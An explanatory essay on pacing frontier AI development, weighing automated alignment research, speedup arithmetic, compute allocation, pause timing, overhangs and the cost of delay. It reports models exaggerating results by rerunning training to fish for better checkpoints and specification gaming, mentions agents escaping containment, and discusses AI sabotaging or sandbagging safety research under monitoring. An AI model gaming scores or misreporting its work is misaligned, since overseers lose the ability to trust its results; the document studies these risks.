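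AI systems could do much of the technical work, such as designing tamper-resistant chips, writing inspection software and searching satellite images. Greenblatt and Larsen consider much of this work easy to check, since one group of AI systems can try to defeat a device that another group has designed. An AI auditor might also protect secrets by reading a company's training code and telling the rival only whether the company had kept the rules. Both governments would have to trust the auditor, however.

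People still have to install the devices and settle disputes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes checks built into hardware as feasible in principle, though some are more mature than others. Friedman notes that, by the *AI 2040* project's assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet and core work on inspections has not started or is behind schedule. Each side would also have to trust that its rival wasn't using the inspections to spy. AI labor can speed up the engineering but does much less to reduce that distrust.

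### What would it take to automate alignment research?

Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important use of AI labor for safety. His milestone is a system that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building this system must be at least as easy as aligning a superintelligence, because anyone who could align a superintelligence could also build the automated researcher. Once it exists, it can work faster than people and in many copies at once.

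Carlsmith also expects that any AI capable of escaping human control could do alignment research at this level. Someone would then probably have a capable enough system before a catastrophe, though perhaps not for long. The harder problem is getting good research out of it and knowing that the research is good. Carlsmith distinguishes types of research by how people check them:

| Type of research | How people check it | Where it is common |
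|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | Measure whether the score went up | Capabilities research |
| Normal science | Experiments, testable predictions, mathematical proof | Much of alignment research, some capabilities research |
| Conceptual research | Mostly by thinking and arguing about it | Philosophy, forecasting, the rest of alignment research |

People have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker one with philosophy. Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental alignment research first and use it to develop better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, AI assistants could point out flaws in another system's argument. Researchers could also study how a system behaves on questions they can check to predict how it will behave on questions they can't.

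These methods may not be enough. Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance could enable average crowd workers to judge new string theory research, and people may have similar trouble judging an AI's ideas about superintelligence. In the discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors agrees that making AI systems competent at philosophical questions may be very difficult and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

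Alignment is also a young field, so there are few examples of excellent work to train a model on and few experts to grade its attempts.

Some people expect the approach to fail. On Carlsmith's understanding, the leaders of MIRI think even human researchers can't make enough progress on alignment without first finding a way to enhance human intelligence. That would take a long time, so on their view AI labor can't replace a long pause.

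### How much faster would the whole job go?

Even excellent AI researchers can speed up only some of the work. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times as fast. Suppose nobody can speed up half of the work, and AI makes the other half ten times as fast. A job of 20 months then takes 10 months for the slow half and one month for the fast half, or 11 in all, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

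| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if AI is 10 times as fast | Limit if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The work that AI doesn't speed up might consist of long training runs, experiments waiting for chips, and people reviewing results. As AI gets faster, these take up a larger share of the total time, so speeding up another tenth of the work can matter more than a faster model. If AI already does 80% of the work at ten times the old speed, doubling its speed raises the overall speedup from 3.6 times to 4.2. Having it do 90% of the work at the original tenfold speed raises the overall speedup to 5.3.

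Nobody knows the real shares. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. To turn such ratings into an overall speed, researchers would also need to know how much time each task takes and which tasks can't start until others finish.

### How well does AI do research now?

AI is much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days to work and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both.

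In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly by copying older methods, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

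Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The researchers had to check every result themselves. If people also have to check every result in alignment research, checking becomes a large part of the work that AI can't speed up.

AI agents are also weak at choosing research questions. The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) chose their own questions and completed five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and at best good enough for a workshop. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models scored 65% on the everyday work of a research organization, such as planning projects and designing graphics.

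The developers' own reports are more favorable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it warns that lines of code measure quantity better than quality. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even a real fourfold gain on 60% of the work behind a new model would make the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast.

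OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) notes that this figure measures running time, not discoveries. OpenAI also expects overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) says OpenAI reported in November that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

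These results may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. On the present evidence, AI labor already speeds up engineering a great deal, but people still choose the questions and decide which results to believe.

### Does safety gain more than capabilities?

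Suppose AI labor starts to help in month 12 of the two-developer example, when A is 12 months from the dangerous level and safety researchers have 24 months of work left. If AI makes capabilities research 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times as fast, A reaches the dangerous level in the middle of month 16, with only half of the safety work done. Without AI labor, two-thirds would be done by the time A got there. If the speed-ups are swapped, A gets there in month 19, with about 99% of the safety work done. Whether AI labor leaves the world more or less prepared in this example depends on which kind of research it speeds up more.

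Capabilities research has the advantage of clear scores. When Anthropic asked models to speed up the training code for a small AI model, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes another case, in which one model was given a fairly vague instruction and carried out the later stages of another's training. But clear scores can also encourage cheating. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on training an image classifier as quickly as possible, and Claude Fable 5 was the best both at the task and at gaming it.

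Some safety research has clear scores too. Anthropic gave a group of agents the problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

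Capabilities research may also depend more on huge training runs, which AI labor can't shorten much, while safety researchers can do many experiments on existing models. Companies want to automate many kinds of hard-to-check work, so they have commercial reasons to develop better ways of checking it. Carlsmith takes some comfort from that, but warns that these methods may arrive only after AI has begun to improve very rapidly. For now, though, AI labor probably helps capabilities research more than safety research, because more of the work has a score that AI can improve without human judgment, and because companies assign far more AI labor to it.

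### Does automated research remove the need for a slowdown?

AI may do enough alignment research that nobody has to slow down, as some people conclude, but only if most safety research is work that AI can do and people can quickly check. In the example, A is 12 months from the dangerous level when safety researchers have 24 months of work left, so safety research would have to go at least twice as fast as capabilities research from then on. If AI can't speed up half of the safety work, even infinitely fast AI can only double the pace of safety research, and the work would be ready in time only if AI didn't speed up capabilities research at all. If AI makes 80% of safety work ten times as fast, capabilities research can go up to 1.8 times as fast before safety falls behind.

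The companies building automated researchers don't all draw that conclusion either. OpenAI hopes such systems will help solve alignment, but says this doesn't make rapid self-improvement something it should necessarily pursue. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist was hoping for a slowdown when the company published its progress in September. Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important even if automated alignment research works, because rushing that research while AI rapidly improves itself would be very dangerous. Carlsmith also admits that companies may use the hope of automated safety research as cover for moving ahead.

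AI labor can even make a slowdown more valuable. At the original pace, a month of delay lets researchers do one thirty-sixth of the safety work in the example. If AI labor lets them work 3.6 times as fast, they do a tenth of it in the same month.

Carlsmith doubts that AI labor should go mainly into making a slowdown happen, because restraint is "an especially political problem" that depends on the decisions of people and institutions, so more AI labor may not help much. The formula for partial speed-ups applies here too. Suppose a treaty needs six months of technical work followed by 18 months of negotiation and ratification. AI that does the technical work ten times as fast shortens the total from 24 months to 18.6, which is still too long if A is only 12 months from the dangerous level.

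Governments can save more time by starting the technical work before they want a treaty. If an accident or a demonstration then changes their minds, negotiators won't have to wait for the tools. Such events can change opinions faster than anyone can build an inspection system. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was part of what changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. Even Carlsmith thinks AI labor might make new forms of restraint realistic. But AI labor can more reliably develop the tools for a slowdown than persuade people to want one.

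### Who gets the chips?

AI labor runs on chips that a company could also use to train new models or serve customers. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, which is more than Anthropic spent on its whole experiment on supervising stronger models. So at least some useful safety research is cheap by the standards of frontier companies, and whether it happens depends largely on what their leaders choose to fund.

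A pause in frontier work would free chips for safety research. If a company uses 60% of its chips for frontier work, 30% for customers and 10% for safety research, stopping frontier work could give safety researchers seven times as many chips. But a treaty that restricted running existing models as well as training new ones could leave safety researchers with less AI labor than before.

The company also has to divide its safety budget between research and gaining time. Suppose AI labor makes safety research 1.5 times as fast from month 12, so the work is ready in month 28, and has no effect on capabilities. Moving a quarter of that labor to inspection tools cuts the speed to 1.375 times, if the benefit shrinks in proportion, and delays the research by about a month and a half. On average, the switch gains time if it raises the chance of a 12-month joint pause by more than 12 percentage points.

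That calculation favors inspection tools when governments are nearly ready to agree but are held back by the lack of a reliable way to check compliance. If one of them would refuse any treaty, better tools add little, and the chips are better used for demonstrations of risk or more safety research. The first few researchers and AI systems assigned to a neglected problem also tend to achieve more than the next few, so a company unsure about the politics has reason to fund some of each.

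### Can people trust the AI that does the work?

A misaligned AI could sabotage the research meant to correct it, or pretend to be less capable than it is. Carlsmith compares checking its work to a manager reviewing an employee's work, which can be less strict if the manager expects honest mistakes than if he suspects the employee of trying to ruin the company. Science has rarely had to guard against much sabotage, so its usual methods of review may not be strict enough.

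Carlsmith sees several ways to use AI labor anyway. The first systems able to do the research may not be plotting against anyone, particularly if they resemble current models, which Carlsmith thinks are quite unlikely to be plotting. If later systems do plot, researchers may be able to detect or prevent it. As a last resort, people could use systems they distrust for work they can check very thoroughly, while preventing them from doing harm in other ways. Carlsmith finds that prospect frightening and would rather slow down.

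Greenblatt's 2024 comment describes extending trust to AI systems gradually. At first, people restrict and monitor the systems as if they were hostile. They relax some restrictions once they have ruled out deliberate deception, and rely on the systems' judgment only after testing it on hard questions whose answers they can check. Each stage takes time, so a developer with a short lead may have to choose between trusting its AI systems too early and using less of their labor.

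Countries face the same problem with inspection tools. Carlsmith is less worried about checking AI work on such tools than about checking conceptual alignment research, because engineers can test whether a monitoring chip works. But a hidden flaw could let a secret project go unnoticed for years. A government is unlikely to accept inspection software written by a rival's AI until its own engineers and AI systems have tried hard to break it.

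## When is extra time worth most, and when does it cost too much?

A developer can delay early, while AI systems are still little help with safety research, or shortly before the systems become dangerous, when they help most. The argument for the later delay, called buying "end time", is that each month is worth more then, because researchers can study nearly dangerous systems and use them to do much of the work.

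Suppose one developer, with no rival, reaches the dangerous level in month 24. Its safety researchers finish one unit of work a month at first and three a month once useful models arrive in month 18. By month 24 they have finished 18 + 6 × 3 = 36 units.

| Delay | Useful models arrive | Dangerous level | Safety work finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 24 | 36 units |
| 12 months, before month 18 | 30 | 36 | 48 units |
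| 12 months, just after month 18 | 18 | 36 | 72 units |

The late delay adds 36 units and the early one adds 12, so four months of delay after month 18 add as much as a year of delay before it. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that research speed triples, and nobody has measured the real ratio. If useful models did not speed up safety research, both delays would add 12 units.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a similar pattern and calls it a "safety windfall". Once the real system exists, researchers can test and modify it. He supposes that their progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several years and very slow after that. In some of his scenarios, the best plan is to speed up early development to reach the windfall sooner. Amodei makes a similar case for slowing down at "this most treacherous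 stretch of the journey".

Bostrom's pause begins after the system exists but before its developer deploys it. This is after the first crossing on the timeline, so the plan relies on the developer to contain a dangerous system while studying it. OpenAI failed to contain its agents at least twice in 2026, which is a reason to begin the pause somewhat earlier.

A careful developer that slows down early may also have no lead left when it needs one. Suppose a rival will reach the dangerous level in month 30, so the developer in the example can delay by six months at most. Its researchers finish 42 units by month 30 if it uses those months before month 18, and 54 if it uses them afterward. If it has used them early, it can't pause again near the end without letting the rival go first. Some people who favor slowing down oppose an early slowdown, even by all the leading companies together, because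 less careful companies could catch up.

An early slowdown shrinks the lead less if the rival depends on the leader's work. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they believe this is true of Chinese companies.

### At what level should a developer stop?

In Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for *AI 2040*, a company with a short lead should by default stop scaling once its models are capable enough to take over safety research and AI development, if people could trust them. The rule assumes the company can control its models until then by restricting and monitoring them. Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some risk of losing control before that point in exchange for more time after it.

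The rule has exceptions in both directions. A company might stop sooner if its controls stop working, if its lead is long enough for more than one slowdown, or if its rivals advance mainly by stealing its work. It might continue if it could control stronger models and they would speed up the research, though a speedup is less likely if the limit is how fast people can understand and check the work. It might also continue if it had a reliable way to keep stronger models from secretly working against their overseers, or if it needed them for something else, such as human enhancement. In a company that refuses to slow down, the safety team may have to wait for stronger models to finish its most basic work.

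Someone also has to notice when the models reach the stopping point. Kaplan notes that developers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which can help. But a model could still pass the stopping point during reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't account for. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to scale past that point too quickly.

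*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares waiting for a danger threshold to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover also thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A company under pressure could then convince itself and its auditors that it is safe to pass the threshold.

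Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants to stop much sooner. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, far longer than any company's lead.

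This is consistent with the example, which compares delays of the same length. A three-year delay before month 18 adds 36 units, as much as a one-year delay after it. An early halt that leads to a long agreement can gain more than a late pause of only a few months.

Another reason to begin early is practice. Lifland considers Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to develop more capable ones useful partly for this purpose. A company that has rehearsed a pause knows which jobs it can stop quickly and who has the authority to stop them. The direct gain in time is modest, according to Lifland's median projections:

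| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait throughout | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Six of the longer waits would total 12 to 18 months, but researchers can keep working with the previous model during them. Lifland projects that Anthropic's other step, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this may be a slight underestimate.

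An early pause can also backfire. Bostrom warns that people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. Small, planned rehearsals seem less likely to cause this than a moratorium justified by predictions of imminent catastrophe. But Carlsmith points out that the world may become more dangerous as AI makes biological weapons easier to build. A late pause would then mean living longer with more dangerous tools, which favors pausing earlier.

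### Does progress rush ahead after a pause?

Chips and methods may keep improving during a pause in training stronger models, and companies can use all the improvements at once when the pause ends. People call this stored-up potential an overhang. Bostrom warns that it could lead to explosive advances, riskier than steady progress, in a world that has not had the chance to adapt to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until people could build superintelligence on consumer hardware, and then nobody could control who built it.

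In the example, useful models normally arrive six months before the dangerous level. Suppose a 12-month early delay leaves an overhang that cuts those six months to three. Researchers then finish 30 + 3 × 3 = 39 units, only three more than they would have finished without a delay. If the overhang cuts the six months to less than two, they finish fewer than the original 36, so the delay leaves the world less prepared.

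A delay just after month 18 is safer in this respect, because researchers have already finished 54 units by the time the delay ends. But a sudden jump could still take a developer well beyond the level at which its safety measures work.

How much builds up depends on what the pause restricts. A ban on large training runs lets chip factories and small experiments continue, while a limit on chip production leaves less computing power to release later. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies shift computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety. In its example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. If the company could switch back all at once, the computing power for capabilities research would more than triple.

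Governments can avoid such a jump by lifting the limits gradually. Carlsmith prefers limits that apply again at each new level of capability, with a decision each time about whether to continue, and thinks it is misleading to picture one long pause after which the race resumes as before.

Some opponents fear instead that progress would never recover. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long slump in funding. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. If investment collapsed, companies would also buy fewer chips, so this objection and the fear of a large overhang can't both be fully right.

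Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, doubts that people would forget about a technology as valuable as AI, and considers stopping dangerous AI soon far more important than the risk of stopping too much.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, rejects pausing AI progress because it might resume from a worse position, and prefers adjusting its speed. Adjusting the speed reduces the danger of a jump in progress, but only if someone can still slow development further when necessary.

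### What is the time for?

The length of a useful delay depends on what people plan to do with it. If human researchers have to solve alignment and the problem is hard, Carlsmith expects them to need a very long time, because they are few and slow. Automated research could take much less time, though it is still subject to the limits on AI research labor. Bostrom's windfall suggests a delay of months or a few years for automated research, and that delay has to come when capable models are available.

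A delay can also buy time for institutions. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A. Much of that work doesn't need near-dangerous models, so time gained early is useful for it. It is also better to have a treaty ready a year too soon than a year late, when it may be worthless.

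Human enhancement, which MIRI's leaders think alignment requires, would take longest. Carlsmith expects methods that change the biological brain to take more than a decade. Researchers would have to develop the method and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the alignment research. AI could help with the first step, but the enhanced people would still think at biological speed, and there would be few of them.

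Emulating a human brain on a computer might avoid those limits, because people could copy the emulation and run it faster. But Carlsmith thinks a trustworthy emulation is far off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people are working directly on it. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap includes a very uncertain guess that emulation would take three to five years with powerful AI systems and a massive, well-funded effort. Either form of enhancement needs far more time than a company's lead can provide. The biological form needs the kind of long international halt that Carlsmith thinks would be hardest to maintain.

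Under Plan A, the pause can last as long as alignment remains unsolved, according to Rodriguez and Cox. That avoids committing to an end date that may be too early, but it makes the downsides of waiting matter more.

### How much does waiting cost?

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging, as Bostrom expects, a year's delay could result in tens of millions more deaths. Amodei feels this urgency personally because his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

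Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who would otherwise die. He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes superintelligence would give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for the rest of their lives, so they would live about 1,400 more years. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

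However, few people propose never launching, and waiting can make the launch safer. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually months or a few years. It is short if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is much longer only in some cases, such as when the initial risk is very high and falls slowly.

Carlsmith uses similar reasoning but finds a delay of several years easier to justify. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith puts existential risk from other causes, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and remove the other existential risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this reduction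 is quite easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades.

A simple calculation shows how much the assumed cost matters. Suppose the risk from AI, *p*, falls at a steady rate of 20% a year, and each year of waiting carries a chance *h* of losing what a successful launch would save. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the yearly improvement equals the yearly loss:

0.2*p* = *h*(1 − *p*)

If the risk from AI starts at 20%, the best delays are as follows.

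| What waiting puts at risk | Yearly loss, *h* | AI risk at the best launch date | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of existing people, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 11% | 3 years |
| Lives of existing people, at Carlsmith's death rate | 0.75% | 3.6% | 9 years |
| Humanity's survival, at Carlsmith's rate for other risks | 0.1% | 0.5% | 18 years |

The last figure is probably too high, because safety research is likely to slow once researchers have solved the easier problems. But the table shows two reasons why Bostrom and Carlsmith differ.

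One is the death rate, which Bostrom puts at 2.5% a year by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, and he is right for a short delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the population a year, because most people now alive are far from old age. The rate among these people would rise over several decades as they aged.

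The other reason is whose interests count. In a note introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the original plan was to analyze existential risk separately, and that an overall verdict would have to include other factors. Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations, who lose everything if humanity dies out but relatively little if superintelligence comes a few years later. Giving them that weight favors the longer delays at the bottom of the table.

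In Bostrom's analysis, older people should prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal, because they have less time to wait. But in *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

According to the estimates that accompanied *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, the risk of takeover is about 45% if companies race and 19% under Plan A, which includes a ten-year delay. If a takeover kills everyone, a person has about a 55% chance of surviving the race. Under Plan A, the person must survive both the ten years and the launch, which has a chance of about 75% at Carlsmith's death rate and 63% at Bostrom's. Plan A is therefore better even for existing people. A shorter delay might be better still if most of the safety gains came in the first few years.

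Waiting for near certainty is harder to justify. If the risk from AI has already fallen to 1%, waiting another ten years adds about one percentage point of other existential risk, so it would not lower total existential risk even if it removed the risk from AI completely. Carlsmith therefore objects to advocates who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

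### Which ways of buying time carry this cost?

A measure postpones the benefits of superintelligence only if it delays the first successful launch. A joint pause delays the launch for the pause's full length, while a leader that slows down alone delays it only until its rival catches up. Slowing a rival delays both the first crossing and the benefits if that rival would have been first, but neither if it is behind and the leader keeps going.

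How much harm waiting does also depends on which systems people can use in the meantime. Plan A allows AI far more capable than today's, and Rodriguez and Cox report that its scenario has economic growth of about 85% in 2032–33, years before superintelligence. If weaker systems also reduced the death rate, waiting would do less harm. Bostrom doubts that they would do so quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. Delaying public release makes customers wait for useful products without delaying when AI reaches the dangerous level.

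Speeding up safety work doesn't require anyone to wait, and by reducing the risk sooner it can shorten a pause. Its main drawback is that it takes researchers and chips that companies could have used for something else. But *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that developers who care mostly about their own survival may accept more risk than would be good for humanity. Better safety methods could lead them to launch while the danger to everyone else is still too high.
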